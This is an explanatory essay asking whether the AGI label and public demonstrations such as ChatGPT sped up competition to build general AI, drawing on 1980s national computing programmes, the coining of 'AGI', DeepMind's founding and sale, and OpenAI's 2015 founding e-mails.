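# Did the AGI label and public demonstrations speed up the competition to build general AI?

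## What is being asked, and how a counterfactual can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Several companies say their goal is to build one, including OpenAI, which released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies and governments have since invested very large sums in such systems. Many people describe this spending as a race that began with ChatGPT's release.

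Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) opens with a typical version of the claim, that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". The same paragraph mentions Google's internal alarm, a $10 billion investment by Microsoft, a rush among Chinese firms to build chatbots, and a new conviction in Silicon Valley that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a great deal. These are separate claims. Microsoft's investment could be entirely the result of ChatGPT while the Chinese chatbots had little to do with it, or the reverse, and a belief about AGI is a different kind of thing from an investment or a product.

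Other writers have used the same phrase for something narrower or older. Capelouto (2023), in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, meant a rush among large technology firms to release rival chatbots. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'*, written seven weeks after the release, meant a contest between the United States and China. If that contest was already growing, ChatGPT cannot have started it. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) makes a more technical objection, that the chatbot "did not come out of nowhere", and traces it back to neural networks of the 1980s. That is true, but rivalry over an old technology can still be new.

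### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary more than the short one above suggests. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and put ChatGPT on the second lowest, "Emerging". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Companies can compete to build AGI without agreeing on what it is, but outsiders then have no way to check a claim that one of them is about to succeed.

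The AGI label here means the term itself, used to name a goal, a company's mission or a contest, regardless of what machines can do at the time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds that such terms influence how people think about the systems. The two remarks are compatible, since a good slogan influences people and perhaps where money goes, but neither is a measurement of the label's effect.

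A public demonstration is a match, release or product that shows outsiders what an AI system can do. It has a known date, so an observer can compare the weeks before and after it. The AGI label has no such date because it spread over years in papers, pitches and interviews, often by people who already intended to build AGI. The label and the demonstrations therefore need separate assessments, and strong evidence that ChatGPT sped up the competition would not by itself show that the label did.

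In a race, actors speed up because they expect rivals to get there first. Two firms that each double their spending every year because customers keep paying are racing only if at least one of them would have gone slower without the other. Racing and independent growth are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce the same rising curve.

### Downstream of an event, or caused by it

Suppose an alarm clock wakes a woman at seven, and her small son comes in at five past seven every morning whether or not it rings. Everything she does that day, from breakfast to work, follows from the alarm. Without it, nearly all of this would still happen five minutes later, so the alarm's causal effect is those five minutes. They can still matter a good deal if they determine whether she catches her train.

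The counterfactual is what would have happened without the event if everything else had stayed the same. Without ChatGPT, another company about to release a similar chatbot might have had the same effect. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Google was "fast-tracking" the rollout of a chatbot built on PaLM, its existing language model. The word "fast-tracking" suggests that at least some of what followed ChatGPT's launch would have happened anyway, but later.

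A timing effect changes when something happens, but not whether it happens. An effect on the total amount invested is stronger, because it means that money, chips or people went into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere for good. An event can also change the direction of investment, meaning which kind of AI gets the money or which actors build it, and this effect can be large even if the total doesn't change. For example, if Microsoft would otherwise have spent its $10 billion on its own AI laboratories a year later, the deal changed the date and the recipient but not the total. If the money would otherwise have gone into video games, the deal increased the total.

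How much an early demonstration can shift later dates depends on what limits progress. If the only limit is the price of computing, a demonstration shows the public one stage of the work sooner, but AGI, if it comes, still arrives when chips are cheap enough. If the limit is ideas, and firms want to see one idea work before they pay for the next, a demonstration completes a step for every firm at once and moves all the later steps earlier. Neither account is right by itself, because computing and ideas can partly substitute for each other. But even if two people agree on every fact about 2022, the one who puts more weight on ideas will attribute a much larger effect to ChatGPT.

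### The size of a timing effect

For a quantity on a steady trend, a short formula gives the size of the shift. Let yearly spending start at Q and grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it stands at Q·g^t. An event now lifts it by a fraction x, once, and growth carries on from the higher level at the old rate. At time t the lifted series stands at (1+x)·Q·g^t. The old series would have reached that height Δ years later, where g^Δ = 1+x. Logarithms on both sides give

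Δ = ln(1+x) / ln(g)

With spending that doubles each year (g = 2) and a rise of 5% (x = 0.05), Δ is 0.0488 / 0.6931 = 0.070 years, or about 26 days. Other values are as follows.

| One-off rise | Trend grows 10% a year | Trend doubles each year | Trend quadruples each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6 months | 26 days | 13 days |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 7.3 years | 1 year | 6 months |

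The faster a trend is growing, the less time a one-off rise saves. An extra 5% puts a slow-growing industry half a year ahead of its trend, but a fast-growing one only a few weeks ahead.

The arithmetic holds only if the lift is permanent and g keeps its old value. If firms bought in March the chips they would have bought in June, spending falls back to the old line and the lead disappears. A real race would probably raise g, because each firm responds to the other's latest increase, and the lead would then grow with time. A change from g = 2 to g = 2.2, with no jump at the start, puts spending about eight months ahead of the old line after five years. The formula gives the shift in spending, which may differ from the shift in what the machines can do, because a shortage of chips, electricity or good ideas can limit how much the extra money improves them.

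### Four kinds of evidence

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews ways to test whether a belief changed the world, and ranks experiment first. In a classroom experiment, for example, researchers pick some pupils at random, persuade the teacher that they have special promise, and compare them with the rest at the end of the school year. Biggs concedes that no such experiment is possible for most of what sociologists care about. The same is true of the history of AI, since nobody can rerun 2022 without ChatGPT, and the evidence that remains is weaker.

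The most direct evidence is what people wrote and said in e-mails, budgets, board papers and interviews. It is also the best guide to motive, and whether a contest counts as a race depends on motive. But people who know how events turned out tend to remember the turning points as clearer than they were. Their interests can also shape what they say. A founder raising money benefits from saying that rivals are close behind, and the same founder benefits from telling a regulator that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. Documents written before the outcome was known are free of hindsight, but these interests can still distort them.

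A comparison estimates an event's effect by taking the change in an actor exposed to it and subtracting the change in a similar actor that was not. With ChatGPT, it is hard to find an actor that was not exposed. OpenAI did not offer the service in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Gordon noted from Hong Kong, but Chinese firms read the news and, according to Quartz, hurried to build their own chatbots. When an event also affects the comparison group, the subtraction understates its effect. It can also overstate the effect, because the firms that respond first to a demonstration may be those that were already preparing, in which case some of the gap between them and slower firms would have opened anyway.

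An event study measures how prices or behaviour change just after an event, compared with what one would have expected without it. For a company's shares, the expectation usually comes from their past relation to the market. If that relation is a line with intercept α and slope β, the abnormal return on a given day is R − (α + β·M), where R is the return on the shares and M is the return on the market. The method's strength is its short window, which leaves little time for other events to affect the result. Quartz reported an example from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the odds that OpenAI had the best model fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. It is hard to attribute the fall to anything but the release. But the odds measure which firm bettors thought was ahead, not whether any firm then spent more. Share prices have the same limit,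 since a rival's shares may fall because investors expect it to lose or because they expect it to spend heavily to keep up. An event study also misses effects that investors anticipated before the event or understood only much later.

Another test is to look for a trend break in long-run data on spending, chips and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A trend break is a change in growth rate or level that is too large to be noise around the earlier trend. The analyst extends the earlier trend and attributes the gap between it and the actual figures to the event. Biggs describes similar reasoning in research on bank failures, where economic historians try to predict each failure from the bank's accounts and outside shocks, and a self-fulfilling panic becomes a plausible explanation if the prediction fails. But the gap also includes the effects of everything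 the analyst left out, such as interest rates or a better chip. Construction takes time too, so spending on data centres that firms ordered before an event shows up after it. A real effect may also be too small to detect, as a shift of 26 days would be in yearly figures.

Budget papers and spending figures have different faults, so a dated budget paper is stronger evidence when it agrees with a break in the spending figures than when it agrees with another budget paper.

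### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Trend comparisons have a further weakness, because people's expectations can affect the trend itself. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a sound bank in 1932 that becomes insolvent within two days because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief come true. He contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no effect on the comet. In an example closer to AI, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" move with a "defensive" one, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war. Merton adds that people who make such prophecies will cite the outcome as proof that they were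 right from the start.

Biggs offers a test for whether people made a belief come true by acting on it. If changing only the belief would change the outcome, the belief helped cause it; otherwise, the belief merely followed the facts. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is happening and take their belief for a plain observation. This excludes British drivers, who keep left because they expect others to but know that this is the reason. Dropping the second condition is more useful for technology, where a chief executive may know that his forecasts are influencing his rivals. Predictions can also defeat themselves, which Merton calls "suicidal prophecy". An example would be a warning about an AI race that led everyone to slow down.

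Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, brought expectations into the study of innovation. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. An engineer or a firm makes a broad promise, and sponsors and colleagues break it down into targets. Missing a target then counts as failure, although nobody had to meet it before the promise was made. As results come in, people raise or lower the promise, and the cycle begins again. One of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) applied the idea to those two fields. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before there is a product, when investment has to continue although nobody has yet shown the technology to be useful. AGI was at that stage for decades.

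Scholars in this tradition tend to assume that expectations shape the fortunes of technologies, which is what an outsider would want them to show. *About the network*, the self-description of the Expectations Network, a research group founded in 2002, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for those fortunes. Moore's law, the standard example, illustrates how hard this is to show.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. Chip makers came to plan their production schedules around his prediction, and it held partly because they aimed to meet it. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

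Mollick (2006) found that the history is less tidy than it looks. In 1975 Moore stretched the doubling time to about two years, and thirty years later he said of that forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". The remark plays down his own importance, which is a reason to believe it. The early curve looked smooth partly because Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible, which left him with none for 1965 to 1968. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without that explanation, and his readers saw an unbroken line. Mollick's own fit, to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, gives a doubling about every 26 months and accounts for 76% of the variation. Even this famous trend has enough scatter to hide a shift of some weeks.

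In Mollick's account, rivalry kept the curve going around 1980. American firms had trouble with the 64K generation of memory chips, and almost all of them were late. A few years earlier, this would have delayed the whole generation, and the curve with it. But Japan's government had put a quarter of a billion dollars into a joint research programme of five electronics companies between 1976 and 1979, and Japanese firms released their 64K chips on schedule, almost two years before most of the Americans. From then on, firms that fell behind the curve lost their customers to firms that kept up.

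This means Moore's law isn't clean proof of the power of belief, because competition could have produced much of the progress without that belief. The effects of the two are hard to separate, since a firm that expects its rivals to keep to a schedule has a strong reason to keep to it too. It is easier to see that the trend depended on decisions, because without the Japanese programme, the curve that people now call a law of nature would probably have bent.

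The same goes for the growth of AI training compute. If it continued at its old rate after November 2022, ChatGPT may have made no difference. Or growth may have been about to slow because each new model cost so much more than the last, and investors who had seen ChatGPT paid to keep it going. The curve is identical in both cases. The only way to tell them apart is to look at what firms had ordered before the release and what made them change their plans.

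## Before 2010: how the term AGI arose and who used it

Researchers set out to build general machine intelligence more than forty years before anyone called it AGI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. This goal is close to what people now mean by AGI, but the Dartmouth group called it artificial intelligence.

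The group also wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the major obstacle to progress was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

The AGI label therefore can't have created the goal, but it could still have changed how many people pursued it, how fast, and with whose money. One way to test this is to look for a race to build intelligent machines before anyone used the label, and there was one in the 1980s.

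### The Fifth Generation

In October 1981, Japan announced a national project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems, named for what would be the fifth stage of computer design. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) describes the project as an attempt to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s. The new machines would use many processors at once and draw logical inferences from stored knowledge, so that a user could say what he wanted and the computer would work out how to do it. According to Creative Computing (1984), the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected companies to match or even double that sum.

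Japan had no such machine to show, but its announcement alarmed people in the United States and Britain. Both countries had their own programmes within about two years.

The main American programme was Strategic Computing, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. The programme's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million over the first five years, starting at $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. DARPA promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and chose three military uses for them: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reports that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in pursuit of machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993. That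 was more than its computing office had spent in its first twenty years.

Britain's programme was named after John Alvey, a British Telecom executive who led a government inquiry into how the country should respond to Japan. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives its budget as £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry £150 million. The programme was to last five years and end in June 1988, according to Keliher's *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987).

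The two responses cost more per year than the project that provoked them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total investment in the Japanese project at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years. That is about $42 million a year, compared with roughly $100 million a year for Strategic Computing. The British government's share alone came to about $60 million a year at 1983 exchange rates. Ishikawa's figure may not include what Japanese firms spent of their own money, so the gap may be smaller if they spent as much as their government hoped.

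### Whether fear of Japan was the cause

British ministers gave foreign competition as their reason. When Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the government's decision in April 1983, he told Parliament that the government had set up the Alvey inquiry at the request of the information technology industry, and spoke of "mounting concern in the industry at the increasing threat of overseas competition", according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates. In the House of Lords the following January, a speaker called the launch of Japan's programme "a new epoch in IT" (Hansard, 1984). But the firms that asked for the inquiry also stood to gain from the £200 million that followed, so they had a reason to sound alarmed. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, had said in February 1983 that a programme of this size would determine the course of a very significant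 proportion of the industry's research (Hansard, February 1983).

The American evidence is better because Roland and Shiman interviewed the people who ran the programme and compared their accounts with documents. The two historians had refused from the start to rely mainly on the participants' accounts. DARPA paid for the study at first but withdrew its support before the book was finished.

They found that competition from Japan was the argument that did the most to sell the programme to Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, had warned in a book written with Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to take a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but members of Congress believed him. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to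 DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended that he spend substantially more.

Cooper did not believe in the threat. He and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who had conceived the programme, had both visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper admitted years later, and he said he had gone to Japan to collect material for this argument. The admission is late, but more credible because it doesn't flatter him. In the executive summary of its plan, DARPA justified the programme by the needs of the armed forces and by recent advances in AI and microelectronics, without mentioning Japan.

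So Congress was racing against Japan, but the heads of the agency that spent the money were not. Official statements are a poor guide to motive in such cases, because an official who wants money for other reasons will appeal to whatever fears the funders already have.

Without Japan, DARPA would probably still have got a programme of some kind. The Reagan administration was increasing defence spending, and Cooper had worked out how to fit Strategic Computing into its plans before anyone drafted the proposal. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* argues that economic rivalry with Japan was "almost a sideline concern" for many policymakers, who worried more about the Soviet Union. Federal funding for mathematics and computer science was also recovering, and in 1983 it regained its 1967 level, adjusted for inflation. Still, Japan's announcement probably made the programme easier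 to pass, and perhaps larger.

The case is stronger for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American firms formed in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Its founders wanted some of the advantages that Japanese firms got from working together under their government. In 1984, Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures. *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, counts the consortium among the responses to Japan, along with Alvey and the European programme ESPRIT. It is hard to see why competing American firms would have pooled their research at that time without Japan.

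### How the programmes ended

None of the three programmes produced the intelligent machines that had justified it. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins reprints a New York Times story from June 1992, when the Japanese project was closing. The project had missed many of its goals, Japan's computer industry did not want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper said the project fell short because Japan's patience, which Americans had feared, kept it on a path that had looked sensible in 1982 while the industry went elsewhere.

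Strategic Computing lasted until 1993. Its managers dropped the parts that were not working, kept the strong ones, and called the result "high performance computing". Already in a December 1984 report for the Pentagon, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important computers, doubted that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had chosen. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with remarkable technical successes, but it did not achieve machine intelligence.

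Alvey's achievements are harder to assess. Brian Oakley, who directed the programme for four years, later wrote a memoir of it with the journalist Kenneth Owen. According to a review published by Maxapress, the memoir lacks a mature assessment of the difference the programme made to Britain's technical capabilities.

The episode shows that governments and firms can compete to build intelligent machines without the term AGI or a public demonstration. But the contest had its own label, "Fifth Generation", which implied that anyone without the new machines was stuck in the fourth generation. People applied the name well beyond Japan, and Jenkin complained that it was "not wholly accurately" used for the kind of research Alvey had studied. So the episode doesn't settle whether a memorable name helps to start a race.

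### A term from a warning about war

After these disappointments, most AI researchers worked on limited tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". The paper was mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Its abstract lists it as a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology held by the Foresight Institute, which promotes that technology.

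Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence as AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. In his view, people had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Machines that could replace them would remove this limit. Each country would then feel pressure to build up its forces first, for fear that a rival might.

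His definition is closer to the one in OpenAI's charter than to a psychologist's idea of intelligence, because it too depends on what work a machine can take over. He also described what would start a race, though he was writing about assemblers. He wrote that there was no race to build them in 1997 because "no one is even close". He expected one to start once it became clear that a project of about five years could succeed. Until then, sceptics would prevail and research would have to pay for itself with immediate results. If the same is true of AI, public demonstrations matter because they persuade governments and firms that the goal is near, which a name alone cannot do.

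The term first appeared in a paper by Gubrud that warned of an arms race, but hardly anyone took it up. Gubrud had no book, conference series or group of colleagues who wanted to use it. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later made the term popular, learned of the paper only some years after he had begun to use the same words himself.

### The second coinage

Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the term arose again around 2002, while he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implied that other people's AI was not real. He e-mailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but thought it better than the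 alternatives.

One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for nearly the same idea. Goertzel objected that it seemed rude to imply everybody else's systems were weak. He also objected that philosophers used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, which the editors did not want to argue about. Another advantage of "general intelligence" was that it recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel had doubts about all three words in the new term, and admitted that no real system would ever be completely general.

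Goertzel gives 2005 as the year Springer published the book, but its copyright date is 2007. He also places the second AGI conference in 2010, but the series began in Memphis in 2008 and held its second meeting in 2009. These are small errors, but he had organised much of this himself only a few years earlier, so they show how unreliable remembered dates can be as evidence of timing. The 2007 date means that the first book with the term as its title appeared about five years after Legg suggested the term. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence followed in 2009.

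Outside this group, the term appeared mostly among futurists. In 2007, the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology published Goertzel's "The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality" in the same issue as an article on how to upload a human mind to a computer. Foresight Institute's *Foresight 2010* announced a conference on the "synergy" of AGI and molecular manufacturing. Gubrud had first used the term in the same circle.

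Titles like these show where people used the term but not how often, so they can't be compared with AI funding year by year. But governments put well over a billion dollars into intelligent machines in the 1980s without using the term. By 2010, a book, a journal and a conference series had used it, and there is no sign that any government or large company had increased its AI spending because of it.

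### Rebranding, or a way to discuss a taboo

A sceptic can call the term AGI a rebranding, since it named the aim the Dartmouth group had stated in 1955, described no new method, and came out of a search for a book title. An advocate can reply that after the failures of the 1980s, researchers who admitted to wanting human-level AI risked looking foolish, and a neutral name let them discuss that aim without insulting colleagues who worked on narrower problems.

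Goertzel's reasons for rejecting "Real AI" and "strong AI" partly support the advocate, because they show that he expected hostility and chose "AGI" to reduce it. But the hostility persisted. Legg has said that he kept the term out of his doctoral thesis, completed in 2008, because it was too controversial. Yet he called the thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, so he was evidently willing to write about machines at least as capable as those the term described. The term itself may have been a problem by then, if academics associated it with immortality and mind uploading.

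The label more likely helped a scattered group recognise one another. Someone who wanted to work on general intelligence now had a phrase to search for and a conference to attend, and members could see from the contrast with "narrow" AI what set them apart from the rest of the field. "Strong AI" could have served some of the same purposes, so this particular term mattered less than having a name and regular meetings. The label also didn't create every important connection, since Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had worked for Goertzel before suggesting the term to him.

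## 2010 to 2015: DeepMind, its sale to Google and the founding of OpenAI

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. Hassabis had worked in video games before neuroscience. According to PC Gamer, he had been lead AI programmer on *Black & White* and had founded his own studio. In 2010 they started DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, and set out to build AGI.

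Personal connections link the AGI label to DeepMind, and DeepMind to OpenAI, so if the label sped up the competition anywhere, it probably did so through them. The size of the effect depends on how much each connection resulted from the term, or from the aim behind it, and on what other companies were doing at the time.

### The first investors

DeepMind had no product and did not expect one for years. Neuron Makers, an online history with no named author, calls such a company "close to unfundable" by the usual standards of venture capital. Hassabis had to persuade investors that intelligence was an engineering problem and that his mixture of neuroscience, games and machine learning could solve it.

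It helped DeepMind that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, already took the goal of building general AI seriously. He had given money to the Singularity Institute, a charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, and had spent ten years writing about how machines smarter than people might be built and why they might be dangerous. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose Founders Fund became DeepMind's first large investor.

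LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, also lists the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures, the entrepreneur Scott Banister, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk among the early owners. Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was already worried about the dangers of AI. He has since said that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. So some of DeepMind's early investors backed it partly because they feared what it was trying to build.

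This is good evidence that the aim of building AGI brought in money, because these investors cared about the goal, whereas an ordinary investor would have asked about customers. The aim probably helped with recruiting too, because most academics still avoided the subject and researchers who wanted to work on general intelligence had few other employers.

The evidence that the term itself mattered is weaker. Thiel had supported the Singularity Institute for years before he met Hassabis, and people at its conferences talked about "the singularity" and "superintelligence" at least as often as about AGI. If Legg had never suggested the term, he could still have met Hassabis at the Gatsby unit, and the summit would still have brought them together with Thiel. But without the summit and the people around it, DeepMind might have started some years later, or as a company that sold products.

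### AlexNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest for programs that sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their entry, AlexNet, was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for about a week, using two graphics chips made for video games. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct category for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

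The idea behind AlexNet was decades old, and the main changes were in the amount of data and computing power. Its result would therefore have been just as striking if nobody had ever used the term AGI, which makes it a useful comparison for DeepMind.

That December, the three auctioned their new company, which had no products and no other employees. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind, the youngest and poorest of the four, dropped out early, and Google won with $44 million. A year later, Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the type of network used in AlexNet and later dismissed the notion of AGI. These companies needed better image search, speech recognition and advertising, and they expected neural networks to improve all three.

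The bidding shows that the largest technology firms would have competed for people who knew how to train neural networks even if DeepMind had not existed, though it is less certain what they would have asked those people to build.

### Atari, and the sale to Google

DeepMind's first well-known result combined this kind of network with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In December 2013, the company's researchers described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The program received the score and the last four frames on the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, but not the rules of the games.

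For each possible move *a* in a situation *s*, the network estimated a number Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward if the program made that move and then played well. Usually the program picked the move with the highest number, and sometimes it moved at random to find out what would happen. After a move that earned a reward *r* and led to a new situation *s′*, it compared its estimate with

r + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

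where the maximum is over the next possible moves *a′*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Successive frames of a game are very similar, which can make this kind of learning unstable, so the program stored its past moves and learned from a random sample of them.

The program beat earlier ones on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It remained far below the human on games such as Space Invaders that required planning over longer periods. The researchers had to train it afresh for every game, but they used the same network design and settings each time. This mattered most to people who hoped for AGI because, unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, the method worked on several games that its designers had not prepared it for.

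News that Google was buying DeepMind came out in late January 2014. Estimates of the price range from $400 million to $650 million, according to *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, an article on the trial between Musk and OpenAI. DeepMind had published the Atari paper only about five weeks earlier. That is very little time to begin and complete a purchase of this size, so the paper probably didn't start the negotiations, although DeepMind could have shown Google the same work privately before publishing it.

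At the TED conference in March 2014, Larry Page, Google's chief executive, showed footage of the Atari program and gave it as a reason for his interest in DeepMind. But Google had already bought the company by then, and Page didn't say what he would have paid without the Atari result. Google had also just spent $44 million on three people. By 2014 DeepMind employed several former students and colleagues of Hinton and LeCun, and Google might have paid a good deal for them whatever they were working on.

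The Atari result probably raised DeepMind's price and may have settled the sale, but it was demonstrated privately to a buyer that was already spending heavily on neural networks. The sale then had an effect that Google did not intend, because it put the best-known AGI project inside a company that Musk distrusted.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, e-mailed Musk to say he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, pay them like employees of a start-up, and give the technology to the world through a non-profit.

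This meets the definition of a race, because Altman's reason for proposing to start work on AI was that a rival might otherwise finish first. In June he set out a more detailed plan, in which the mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Musk replied that he agreed on everything. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exchange among the trial exhibits.

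By November the fear had focused on DeepMind. Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make huge counter-offers to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and asked whether he could raise their pay. According to a February 2016 e-mail from Greg Brockman, another founder, the founding team were initially on $175,000 a year, and the day after the launch OpenAI gave each of them another $100,000, a rise of 57%. OpenAI increased their pay because it expected the counter-offers, whether or not DeepMind ever made them.

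Musk replied to Brockman that they would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The founders' later accounts of fearing DeepMind therefore match what he said at the time.

OpenAI's founders said much less in public about their fear of Google and DeepMind. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. In the launch announcement, they mentioned neither company and said OpenAI would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people, and many of the people they wanted worked for the companies they feared. The private e-mails are therefore better evidence of the founders' motives than the announcement is.

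Even so, the e-mails are stronger evidence about Musk than about Altman. Altman wanted Musk's money, and Musk was already known to fear advanced AI, so Altman had reason to mention Google whatever he believed. Robert Cooper had cited Japan in much the same way to get money from Congress for Strategic Computing. But Altman also made plans and raised salaries with DeepMind in mind, which suggests he took the rivalry seriously.

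Competition also affected the sum OpenAI announced. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was less than a seventh of the announced sum and well below the lowest estimate of what Google paid for DeepMind.

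The founders rarely used the term AGI in these documents. Altman wrote "general AI" in June, Musk wrote "strong AI" in November, and the announcement referred to "human-level AI". In April 2016, Musk described OpenAI's goal as "safe AGI" when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early unit of a new supercomputer. The Verge quotes the words "artificial general intelligence" from articles of incorporation that it dates to 8 December 2015, but the quoted purpose is nearly identical to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so it may come from a later amendment. The founders clearly wanted to build a general machine before Google did, though they had not settled on a name for it.

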